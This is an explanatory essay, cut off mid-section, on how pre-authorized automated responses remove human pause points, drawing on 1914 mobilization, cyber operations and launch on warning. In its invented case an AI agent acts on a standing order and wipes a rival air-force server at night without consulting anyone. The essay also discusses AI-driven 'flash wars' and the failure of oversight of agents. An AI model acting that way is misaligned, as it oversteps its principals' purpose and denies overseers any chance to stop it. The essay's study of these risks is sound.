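# Pre-authorized automated responses and the loss of pause points in crises

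## What is a pre-authorized response, and what counts as a pause point?

A pre-authorized response is an action that someone approves in advance and that a subordinate, a timetable or a machine carries out when a stated condition, the trigger, is met, without a fresh decision. An investor who leaves a broker a standing instruction to sell a share if its price drops below $40 has set up such a response, and so has a government whose border troops may return fire without calling the capital. The arrangement saves time and works when the person in charge is asleep or out of contact, but that person makes no decision when the facts arrive.

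A pause point is a moment in a sequence of actions when a person with authority has the time, information and means to stop or change what comes next. In a crisis between states, the absence of a pause point can do harm. Historians and strategists have long argued over whether military plans made in advance remove pause points. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can act through tools as well as give advice. The argument now extends to them because they can hold standing authority of their own.

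### One server and six steps

In an invented case, the defence minister of a mid-sized country signs a standing order in March that lets the AI agent guarding the ministry's networks disable any server that attacks them. One night in October, a server abroad starts breaking into the ministry's logistics system. The server belongs to a rival's air force, which also uses it to carry radar data from the border. Within ninety seconds, the agent traces the intrusion, gets into the server and wipes the software that runs it, but the minister doesn't hear about it until the next morning.

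Parts of this already exist. Since 1 October 2026, Japan's police and Self-Defense Forces have been allowed to hack into servers and delete harmful programs when they detect signs of a cyberattack, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). A senior government figure quoted in TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases, which suggests that the owner of a disabled server might see it as an attack.

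In Japan, police and soldiers carry out the response, but the plan for an automated response is older. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, described a program called MonsterMind that would detect foreign cyberattacks and answer them automatically. It was still "in the works", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent third countries, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The agency declined to comment.

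A response like the one in the invented case has six steps, and a person could in principle stop it at any of them.

1. Detect. A sensor or a program registers something unusual. A person can doubt the reading and check it against another source.
2. Classify. Someone or something works out what the event is and who is behind it. An analyst who looked up the server's owner here would have changed everything that followed.
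3. Decide. Someone or something picks a response. A person could have picked a milder one, such as blocking the server's traffic at the ministry's own boundary, which would have left the rival's machine alone.
4. Authorize. A person with the right to approve the act does so, or refuses.
5. Execute. The act itself. Where it has stages, as breaking in and wiping do, a person can call it off between them.
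6. Recall. Someone calls the action back or undoes it. The ministry could restore the server, if the agent kept a copy of what it wiped, and telephone the rival.

Pre-authorization moves the fourth step to the front. The minister approved the act in March, before anyone could know whose server would be involved in the October intrusion. The other five steps stay where they were, and approving in advance doesn't remove people from them. The ministry could have posted an analyst at the classifying step with the power to hold the agent back, but it posted nobody. That choice was separate from pre-authorization, though the two are easy to make together because the wish for speed is a reason for both.

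### Four conditions for a real pause

A person posted at one of the six steps creates a pause point only if she has sound information about what is happening, the authority to stop the next step, and time to think and act before it begins. It must also still be possible for somebody to halt or undo the action.

These conditions are similar to those that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out for people who supervise AI systems. The paper says an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (she knows enough to see the risk and what would reduce it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power here covers both authority and an action that someone can still halt. Separating the two helps in a crisis, because an officer may have full permission to stop a missile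 that nobody can stop, or a working off-switch that her orders forbid her to use. Time is not a separate item on the list, but an overseer with half a second will have neither the knowledge nor the power in any useful sense. Self-control and intentions depend more on the person than on the moment, so a pause that meets all four conditions for a pause point can still be wasted if the officer has stopped paying attention or wants the strike.

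*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Each of the four conditions can fail this way while the organisation chart still shows a human in place.

Air defence leaves people the least time to decide. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but if more threats come in than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts this as sound human judgment because a commander authorized the gun's use and an operator turned the mode on. That seems right as an account of who is responsible, but the operator has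 no chance to stop and think between shots. Most people would accept losing that chance when a missile is seconds from hitting the ship.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, had the authority to hold fire but acted on faulty information. They mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking Iranian fighter and launched a missile despite conflicting data, killing all 290 passengers, according to a paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website. The paper also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can make a pause ineffective even when the correct data are on the screen.

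Under Japan's new law, an independent panel must approve actions against hostile servers beforehand, according to Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions*. But Dark Reading, a computer-security publication, noted that officers may act without explicit approval from the oversight bodies when time is short. In those cases, the panel has no chance to use its authority to refuse. There are good reasons for an emergency exception, but time is short during much of a crisis, so the panel could often be bypassed.

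Some actions are irreversible. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target where communications are jammed and that nobody can overrule after launch. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Cyber operations can be only partly reversible. A technician can restore a wiped server but cannot undo the conclusions a rival's officers drew during the night their radar feed went dark.

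By comparison, a pause in 2019 met all four conditions. Iran had shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, and President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike. According to The Forge, he cancelled it less than an hour before it was due because he was concerned about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radar installations and missile batteries. The pause changed the response without preventing one, which is all the definition of a pause point requires.

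### From rules of engagement to an agent's own reading

Advance approval can leave a great deal or almost nothing to human judgment at the time. The table lists four forms of advance approval and who makes the judgment in each.

| Form of pre-authorization | Who judges whether the condition holds | Who chooses the means |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | The soldier or officer on the spot | The same person, within limits |
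| Predelegation | A subordinate commander | The subordinate, within the authority handed down |
| Fixed automatic trigger | A machine, using a test that its designers wrote beforehand | The designers, beforehand |
| AI agent with a broad standing order | The agent, by its reading of the order | The agent |

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how far troops may use force. Predelegation goes further by giving subordinates advance authority to use force under stated conditions, so that they make a decision that would otherwise have gone to their leader. In both arrangements, a person looks at the situation before acting and can notice that it is not the one the order was meant for.

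A fixed automatic trigger, such as the Phalanx in automatic mode or MonsterMind as Snowden described it, removes that look. Its advantage is that engineers can write down the conditions under which it fires, test them, and tell the minister what she is approving.

When the minister gives an AI agent a broad standing order, what she approves is much less definite. The order leaves open whether a probe that steals nothing counts as an attack, and whether a server that only relays somebody else's traffic is attacking the ministry. "Disable" could mean wiping the machine, flooding it with traffic or persuading the hosting company to unplug it. The agent settles these questions as they come up, judging whether the condition is met and choosing the means. No earlier form of pre-authorization left both decisions to a machine.

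Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a further difficulty in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Older automated systems had identifiable points at which a human could step in, but an agent produces a stream of small, low-stakes actions whose combined effect can be severe. Reviewing every action leaves little reason to have the agent, while a person who reviews only the overall pattern may see it after the harm is done. Baum and colleagues also distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from the more remote ones behind it. A self-driving car can brake and merge well but still fail to follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The agent in the invented case was very good at its immediate task of stopping an intrusion. But the minister's broader purpose was to keep the country safe, and wiping a rival's air-force server at night did little to achieve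 that. A human subordinate might have understood this purpose from years in the service or from a conversation with the minister. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent can't reliably learn it in either way, so somebody has to write it down in advance.

An agent is not always more dangerous than a tripwire. An agent can look up who owns a server and hold back, while a fixed trigger with no rule about ownership will fire regardless. But the agent's conduct is harder to predict, and the person who signs the order approves actions that nobody has listed.

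Baum and colleagues propose setting rules, limits and "escalation conditions" beforehand. Escalation conditions are circumstances in which the agent must hand the matter to a person. In the invented case, one condition might require the agent to ask the duty officer before touching any machine that belongs to a foreign government. This would restore a pause point, but only if the agent recognised the machine as a foreign government's, and the trouble could start with a misclassified server.

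### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate about human control uses different terms. A person is in the loop if the machine acts only on her command, on the loop if it acts by itself while she watches and can override it, and out of the loop if it acts without any human input. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses these categories. It adds that some on-the-loop weapons are effectively out of the loop because human supervision is so limited. Oversight can also fail with a person in the loop, and the report cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, who wrote that it would be ineffective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp.

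The labels also describe how people operate a machine more than the machine itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a description of another system whose operator can choose to run it with a human in, on or out of the loop. A commander under pressure could presumably change that setting within hours.

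US policy avoids the phrase "on the loop". The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. If it is "operator-supervised", a person can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", a time condition that "on the loop" lacks. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to an American version of the ministry's agent. Just Security adds that AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions do not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

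Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, would drop the loop vocabulary because it implies continuous supervision that even ordinary guided weapons lack. He prefers to speak of human judgment before the use of force, except for nuclear weapons, where the United States committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop. By his standard, the minister's signature in March might well count as the human judgment. It also settles who is accountable for the wiped server. But a country can have perfect accountability without any pause points, and the signature doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the agent in October.

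### Why the usual comparisons are the usual ones

Suppose the rival also has an agent, with an order like the minister's. Tight coupling is a link between steps so direct that one sets off the next with little time or slack to intervene. Inadvertent escalation is a conflict growing more severe although no leader chose that outcome. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala describes a hypothetical case of how tight coupling could produce inadvertent escalation. One side's AI estimates a 70% likelihood of aggression and takes up a defensive stance. The other side's AI classifies the stance as preparation for an attack and reacts, which seems to confirm the original estimate. Marwala calls the result a "flash war".

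Conflicts can also escalate beyond people's control without tight coupling. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the drone's base. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The Forge treats this as uncontrolled escalation, although Israel's leaders chose each Israeli strike. There was enough time between the steps for Russia to intervene and calm things down.

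Writers who worry about faster pre-authorized responses usually cite one of three precedents. The standard example of a plan that, so the argument goes, nobody could halt once it had begun is the mobilizations of 1914, when armies called up their troops and moved them to war positions by timetable. Launch on warning, the example of a grave decision that must be made in minutes, means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices that mostly reverses soon after, in which automated programs react to one another too fast for any person to follow. None of the three involved a machine that interpreted a broad order and chose its own means.

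## Did mobilization timetables take the choice of war away from statesmen in 1914?

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a member of a secret Serb nationalist group, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its backing, and on 23 July the Austrians sent Serbia an ultimatum that hardly any government could have accepted in full. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector. France was Russia's ally, and Britain was friendly with both but had not promised to fight. By the night of 4 August all six countries were at war.

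In the last week of peace, governments argued about mobilization almost as much as about Serbia. The events of that week gave rise to the idea that railway timetables took control away from politicians. Testing that idea requires a day-by-day search for pause points.

### How an army went to war by train

The continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform and relied on reservists living as civilians for the rest. When the order came, the reservists rejoined their units, which then combined into brigades and armies. Guns, ammunition, horses, fodder and supply wagons had to travel with them, as The National Archives explain in an account of mobilization by rail. HistoryNet, a popular history site, says a single German corps needed 6,010 railcars in 280 trains. Staff officers set the line and hour for each train long beforehand, because a late train held up everything behind it.

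In each capital, a ruler or cabinet had to order mobilization at the time, so it was not a fully pre-authorized response. But the military staffs had decided in advance what would follow the order, and in Germany that included an invasion.

Van Evera (1984) reconstructs the reasoning behind Germany's Schlieffen plan in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*. German planners assumed that France would attack if Germany fought Russia, so they expected a two-front war. Germany could mobilize faster than its enemies, but they had more men, so its best chance came in the first few weeks. France was within reach, while a campaign against Russia might go on indefinitely. The plan therefore sent most of the army west, through neutral Belgium and around the French flank. A smaller force would hold the east until France was beaten and trains could bring the rest of the army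 back.

The attack had to begin almost at once because of Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled a vital railway junction. The Germans needed its bridges and tunnels intact and could get them only by arriving before the Belgians had prepared their defences. Special units of the standing army would therefore cross into Belgium and Luxembourg right after the mobilization order, long before the other troops had assembled. To keep the Liège attack a surprise, the planners hid it from the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and possibly even from the Kaiser. Bethmann could therefore consider mobilization without knowing that it committed Germany to attacking a foreign fortress within days.

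Russia's army had offensive plans too, but no task that it had to carry out on the first day, so it could assemble and wait. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) contains an essay by the historian Marc Trachtenberg and replies by two critics, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker. Copeland points to the winter of 1912–13, when Russia and Austria-Hungary both kept forces mobilized on their common border for about three months and the crisis ended without a war. He attributes this to Germany, which held Austria back because its own preparations were unfinished, but the episode still shows that mobilized armies could face each other for months and then stand down.

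### 28 and 29 July: the Tsar takes back an order

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, although its army could not invade for another two weeks. According to a German diplomat whom Van Evera quotes, the purpose was to "forestall any attempt at mediation". The Austrians had a pause point before the declaration and deliberately ended it.

Russia's leaders wanted to answer with a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only, to warn Vienna without threatening Berlin. On 28 July they announced that it would begin the next day. Then their generals told them that no plan for a partial mobilization existed. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, warned that the railways would take a long time to recover from one. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that starting a partial mobilization would make a general one impossible.

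Van Evera suspects that Russian officers deliberately avoided planning for a partial mobilization. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, so a partial mobilization would leave the German frontier exposed, and a civilian might have ordered one if a plan had existed. Some historians also think the generals exaggerated the technical difficulty. That view has some support, since Russia did begin a partial mobilization before switching to a general one less than a day later. But the partial mobilization had barely started by then, so nobody learned how much confusion it would have caused after a week.

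On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II signed orders for both general and partial mobilization. That evening, clerks at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg were preparing to send the general order when the Tsar changed his mind, just after receiving a conciliatory telegram from his cousin the Kaiser. Yanushkevich telephoned the office to stop the dispatch, and the partial order went out around midnight instead. This pause point met every condition, because Nicholas had new information and undoubted authority, and he acted in the last minutes before the clerks would have sent the general order.

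Germany's chancellor, Bethmann, also tried to stop that night. He had thought the Russians were bluffing, but when he learned on 29 July that they had ordered a partial mobilization, he reversed himself. At three in the morning he telegraphed Vienna to demand that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. He wrote that Germany would not let its ally drag it "into a world conflagration". Trachtenberg regards this as one of the most dramatic moments of the crisis. Van Evera, by contrast, thinks the news of the partial mobilization apparently led Germany to decide to attack. He notes that its foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the Russians on 29 July that Germany would have to mobilize in reply. Trachtenberg himself writes that Bethmann "was pulled in both directions", and Bethmann may well have been preparing for war while hoping that Vienna would get him out of it.

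### 30 July: the chief of staff and his telephone

By morning the Tsar's ministers and generals were trying to get him to reverse his decision. Yanushkevich told Sazonov that Russia was in danger of losing "before we had time to unsheath our sword", and the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, foresaw "certain catastrophe". Sazonov feared that Germany would complete its preparations in secret. His fear had some basis, since Russian intelligence had missed Austria-Hungary's mobilization in its border province of Galicia in 1912.

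Sazonov went to see the Tsar that afternoon and argued with him for about an hour until the Tsar gave way. The order for general mobilization went out at six in the evening.

According to the Russian foreign ministry's daily record, Yanushkevich asked Sazonov to ring him as soon as the Tsar agreed to mobilize. He would then disappear and "smash my telephone", so that nobody could reach him with a cancellation if Nicholas changed his mind again. Nicholas would still have had the authority to cancel, but he could not have reached the officer who had to carry out the order. He does not seem to have tried to cancel a second time, so nobody can say whether Yanushkevich would have carried out his plan. If the story is true, it is the clearest attempt that week to destroy a pause point, and an officer planned it because he did not trust the Tsar to stay firm.

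Hours after Chancellor Bethmann had told the Austrians to negotiate, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged them to mobilize against Russia, warning that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". The Austrians now had conflicting advice from the same ally and could follow whichever they preferred.

### 31 July: an ultimatum with something left out

On the morning of 31 July, the German ambassador walked into the Russian foreign ministry carrying one of the red posters that called up the reservists. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera follows here, describes the officials as stupefied. Sazonov had apparently believed Russia could order a general mobilization without Germany finding out immediately. If so, he had pressed the Tsar for a decision without understanding one of its main consequences.

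Berlin had reliable confirmation of Russia's mobilization by 11.45 that morning, and at one o'clock Germany began its own preliminary measures. In the afternoon Bethmann sent Russia an ultimatum, giving it twelve hours to back down. Nicholas had already telegraphed the Kaiser that it was "technically impossible" to stop Russia's preparations, but gave his word that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks continued. He could promise this because the Russian plan allowed the army to mobilize and then wait. The promise did little to reassure the German general staff. Their own plan depended on beating France before the Russian army was ready, so they saw Russian mobilization as almost as bad as an attack, even if the troops stayed put.

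Twelve hours was enough time for the Russian government to think, but it lacked information it needed. Copeland points out that the German ultimatum threatened mobilization without mentioning the declaration of war that Bethmann was already preparing. A minister in St Petersburg who had seen two armies mobilize and go home in 1913 might have thought he could let the deadline pass and keep negotiating.

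On the same day, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to make his strongest offer. If Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have "nothing more to do with the consequences". Albertini thought the offer wise but six or seven days too late. The Germans had learned of Russia's general mobilization before Grey's offer could reach them.

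### 1 August: turning the army round

Germany mobilized and declared war on Russia on 1 August. Timetables do not easily explain the declaration, since the German army did not expect to fight the Russians in earnest for weeks. Copeland argues that its purpose was political, to keep Austria-Hungary and Russia from settling their quarrel at the last minute. Bethmann kept the declaration from all the leading generals except Moltke. When they protested, he told them that international law required it, though Germany showed little concern for international law when it invaded Belgium three days later.

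The Kaiser had just signed the mobilization order when he received a telegram from his ambassador in London, who had misunderstood some vague remarks by Grey and thought Britain would guarantee French neutrality. Overjoyed, the Kaiser called Moltke back and told him to march the whole army east, against Russia alone. Moltke replied that the deployment of millions "cannot be improvised" and that the result would be a disorganized mob with no supplies. He said the arrangements had taken a year to make and nobody could alter them now.

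According to HistoryNet, the Kaiser said, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," referring to the elder Moltke, an earlier chief of staff. The elder Moltke's later war plan would have suited the Kaiser quite well, since it called for the army to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east.

On the first evening of mobilization, the Kaiser halted the opening move of the Schlieffen plan for several hours. He had the division at Trier telephoned and told not to enter Luxembourg. An advance party had already seized a railway station just across the border, and a second party drove after it and brought it back. Moltke later recalled that he had refused to sign the written version of the order. At about eleven that night, a telegram from King George V made it clear that Britain had not made the offer reported to the Kaiser. The Kaiser then let the advance resume, telling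 Moltke that he could do as he liked, and German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

It is uncertain whether the whole army could have been turned round. General Hermann von Staab, who ran the general staff's railway department, heard about the conversation only after the war and took it as an insult. In 1925 he published a book to show that he could have moved four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days. HistoryNet accepts this and adds that a carefully prepared eastern plan existed. But the general staff had stopped updating that plan in 1913, and Staab was defending his department's honour with a calculation that nobody could test. He may still have been right about the trains, but his calculation could not show whether France would have stood by while Germany attacked Russia, France's ally.

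It seems clear that Moltke never asked the one officer who could have told the Kaiser what was possible. That officer was not in the room, and Moltke answered for him.

### War by timetable?

The best-known account of that week takes its name from *War by Timetable*, first published in 1969, in which the British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On this view, the great powers had planned fast mobilizations partly to deter one another, and once one of them began, the rest had to follow or lose. "The deterrent failed to deter," Taylor remarked, and he added that there was a contemporary moral for those who liked to find one. Most readers in 1969 would have understood that he meant nuclear weapons. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, explicitly compares the decision to send the first train to pressing the nuclear button,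 though he concedes that stopping the trains was "not technically impossible".

Two episodes fit Taylor's account well. Russia's leaders wanted a limited response, and the Kaiser wanted a war on one front. Either might have kept the war smaller, but in both cases the generals said the railways made it impossible. The other decisions fit much less well. Austria-Hungary declared war two weeks before its army could act on the declaration, and Germany declared war on Russia although no railway timetable required it.

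Van Evera does not dispute that the plans were rigid, but he attributes their rigidity to what people believed about war. Generals and politicians across Europe thought that attackers had the advantage, despite machine guns, barbed wire and the evidence of several recent wars. If attackers do have the advantage, a small head start can decide the outcome. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists. A planner who believes this sees no reason to prepare for a partial mobilization or for an army that assembles and waits, so statesmen don't have those cautious options when a crisis comes.

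Van Evera calculates that a country could gain at most about two to four days by going first in 1914, because governments detected most of each other's secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Many leaders thought this was a lot. But the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, at one point seemed content for Germany to start mobilizing two or three days after Russia, because it would still finish sooner. Van Evera concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

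His argument explains why several countries had the same kind of plan at once, which Taylor's does not. It is weaker on why this crisis led to war when others in the previous decade had not, since the belief in the offensive already existed then. The political scientist Jack Levy allows for this in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986), where he argues that military routines contribute to war only together with other causes. A rigid plan may do no harm for years, until a government with strong reasons to risk war puts it into effect.

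Trachtenberg finds it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilization cut short a political process that would otherwise have produced a deal. But he adds that there was hardly any political process until military measures began. Bethmann telegraphed Vienna because Russia had started to mobilize, and Grey became more active on the same day. The danger that frightened people into talking also got out of control, and it was useful to Russia partly as a bargaining tool. Trachtenberg also thinks that accounts like Taylor's are popular because they excuse political leaders from blame.

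He argues that the Russians knew the risk. Their government had approved preparations short of mobilization on 24 and 25 July and tried to keep them secret, which would have made no sense if it had thought them harmless. Still, he does not think war was certain by then. In his view, the Russians moved too fast with their army and the British too slowly with their diplomacy, but "the story could easily have been different".

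Copeland agrees with Trachtenberg that mobilization schedules did not force anyone into war, and notes that negotiations were still going on in the final days of July. He disagrees with Trachtenberg about what the German government wanted. The table shows his ranking of Germany's preferences beside the ranking he finds in Trachtenberg's essay.

| Germany's order of preference | Trachtenberg, as Copeland reads him | Copeland |
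|---|---|---|
| 1 | War in the Balkans only | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's support |
| 2 | Negotiated peace | War in the Balkans only |
| 3 | Things as they were | Negotiated peace |
| 4 | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's support | Things as they were |
| 5 | Continental war without it | Continental war without it |

The value of a pause point depends on which of the two rankings is right. If Trachtenberg is right, the Germans took a gamble they would rather not have lost, and another few days might have saved the peace. If Copeland is right, Bethmann expected Russia to outgrow Germany and wanted the war before that happened, so a few more days would have threatened his plans and he would have tried to shorten any delay.

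Copeland reports that on 31 July a senior official in the German foreign office let slip that his government feared only that Russia would climb down "at the eleventh hour". He also reports that the next day, when it looked as if France might stay neutral, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. An admiral who was present wrote the remark in his diary and recorded no surprise from anyone. Schuker reaches a similar view. In Jervis's summary, Schuker holds that talk of preventive war in France and Russia came mostly from soldiers with little power, whereas in Germany the governing elite itself looked for an excuse to strike first.

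Bethmann's telegram of 30 July, sent at three in the morning, is hard to reconcile with this account, because a chancellor who wanted a continental war above all else had little reason to order his ally to negotiate. He certainly cared about putting the blame on Russia, and that may have been his motive. Or he may have lost his nerve when British neutrality began to look unlikely. Van Evera favours something like the second explanation, and his reading of German aims lies between the other two. He thinks Germany narrowly preferred peace to a world war but preferred a war against only France and Russia to peace. Jervis, who introduces the exchange, does not take a side.

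Whichever ranking is right, Taylor's claim holds only in a weaker form. Twice, someone with authority asked for an option that was unavailable because the plans had no partial version, and only the men who had drawn up the plans could say whether an alternative would work. But leaders largely knew what mobilization meant. Germany had warned Russia what would follow, and the general outline of its war plan was an open secret, according to Gavin in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*. Leaders were ignorant of particular details. Sazonov, for example, thought he could keep the call-up quiet, and Bethmann had not learned about Liège. These gaps mattered, but somebody could have told either man beforehand.

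### Railways and cyber weapons

In a chapter for a 2017 book of analogies for cyber conflict, the historian Gavin asks whether the railways of 1914 are a good one. He finds several similarities. Civilians built both technologies for profit, and their commercial and military uses can be hard to separate. Neither decides a war alone. The outcome in 1914 depended on the soldiers who got off the trains, and a cyberattack cannot occupy a country. Both also drew countries into closer contact, which can create shared interests as well as friction. Most importantly, both compress time. An army that once took months to gather could arrive by rail in days, and a cyber operation may take a long time to prepare but can greatly speed up a conflict once it starts.

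Cyber operations differ from railway mobilization mostly in what the other side can see. Railways and the troops on them were in the open, so foreign officers could count the lines leading to a border and work out their purpose. When Russia mobilized in 1914, it put up posters. Cyber capabilities consist largely of software and skilled people, so a rival can barely measure them before use and may not know afterwards who attacked. This removes some of the pressure that the German general staff felt as it counted Russian preparations, but it also removes the warning. Germany learned of Russia's general mobilization in under a day and sent an ultimatum, which Russia could at least answer. A government that doesn't know about a rival's cyber program cannot demand that the rival stand it down, and a government that only suspects such a program may imagine something worse than the truth.

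Cyber operations are also more flexible than railway mobilization, which Gavin describes as hard to adapt once launched. They can be finely adjusted, even during a battle, so a minister today would be less likely to hear that the only choice is all or nothing. But the victim of a small, carefully limited attack learns little from it about how much more is coming, which in Gavin's view makes escalation harder to predict. A government whose communications were attacked could also be unable to see what is happening and "might assume the worst".

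Gavin calls the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit" for two main reasons. First, many people who cite 1914 rely on an account that historians have since revised, in which the war was accidental and the timetables were unstoppable. Second, focusing on technology distracts from politics. He writes that railways did not cause the war, and points instead to Germany's ambitions, which alarmed its neighbours, France's desire to regain its lost provinces, and Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbian nationalism. Similarly, he thinks cyber weapons are unlikely to start a war between great powers by themselves.

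Gavin does take one practical lesson from the July crisis. Europe's governments could move millions of men quickly, but they had hardly any institutions for sharing information and discussing it with enemies, with allies or within their own ministries. Bethmann and Moltke sent Vienna opposite advice on the same day, and nobody asked Staab about the trains. Gavin thinks a regular place for such conversations might have kept the crisis from becoming a great-power war, even if it left the underlying quarrels unresolved. He adds that with cyber operations, information now travels very fast, but the ability to assess it and deliberate may not have kept up.

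## How much time does launch on warning leave, and what stopped the false alarms?

A nuclear missile from a Russian silo would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and launch on warning means firing back within that time. By comparison, Germany gave Russia twelve hours to answer its ultimatum in July 1914. In the United States only the president can order a launch on warning, and he must decide at the time, so the response isn't fully pre-authorized. But planners choose the targets beforehand, and officers have had standing instructions to take smaller steps, such as starting the bombers' engines, without asking him.

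American documents often say "launch under attack" instead of "launch on warning". During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff used both phrases for a launch after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" for a slower response, made only after somebody confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of these plans, said that commanders with predelegated authority had to wait for that confirmation.

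### Where the thirty minutes go

After investigating a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* how the country would learn of an attack. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch, and ground radars would pick up the missiles some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so something that causes a false reading in one should not cause a false reading in the other.

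Officers at four command posts would then confer, in up to three stages. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference" to look at an ambiguous signal. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, saw a possible threat, more senior people joined a "threat assessment conference". Only the third stage, a "missile attack conference", included the president, and by October 1980 nobody had ever called one.

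Figures from several sources give a rough time budget for responding to an attack by land-based missiles. Satellites provide 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In November 1979, commanders took almost six minutes to establish that an alarm was false. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners allow at least five minutes for the launch itself.

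| Stage | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| A missile leaves its silo | 0 | 30 |
| Satellites detect it and commanders get the report | Up to 5 | 25 |
| Commanders judge whether the attack is real | Up to 6 | 19 |
| Crews carry out a launch order (time held back for the end) | At least 5 | 14 |
| Aides find, connect and brief the president | 7 to 11 | 3 to 7 |

The last row is calculated backwards from the time the president would have to decide. Robert Gates, who was then on the White House staff and later ran the CIA, wrote that President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, knew the president would have three to seven minutes. Other estimates from the 1970s varied widely. A naval officer told an advisory committee that the president would have about 20 minutes to decide. Analysts at the arms maker McDonnell Douglas thought that sending and executing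 the order would alone take 15 minutes, which would have left him almost no time to decide. Blair, who had served on a launch crew, said the crews needed three minutes at most.

Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, lists what has to happen in those minutes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. Aides must verify the president's identity, tell him what the enemy seems to want, and take him through his options and the likely deaths from each. He may want to consult advisers who are hard to find. He also has to consider whether the warning comes from a malfunction or a hacker, and he can't recall a missile after launch.

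Missiles launched from submarines near the coast leave less time. A 1981 study for the Reagan administration assumed that attacks on the American command system would come 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. It found that no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time, so the president would have had full authority but no pause point.

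### Silos and submarines

Most of the pressure to decide quickly comes from the land-based missiles, because their silos don't move and an enemy knows where they are. During the 1970s American officials worried that accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each could destroy most of the Minuteman missiles, the US land-based force, in one attack. A president who waited to launch might lose them. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, saw three options for the United States: acquire the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up silos and "move entirely to sea".

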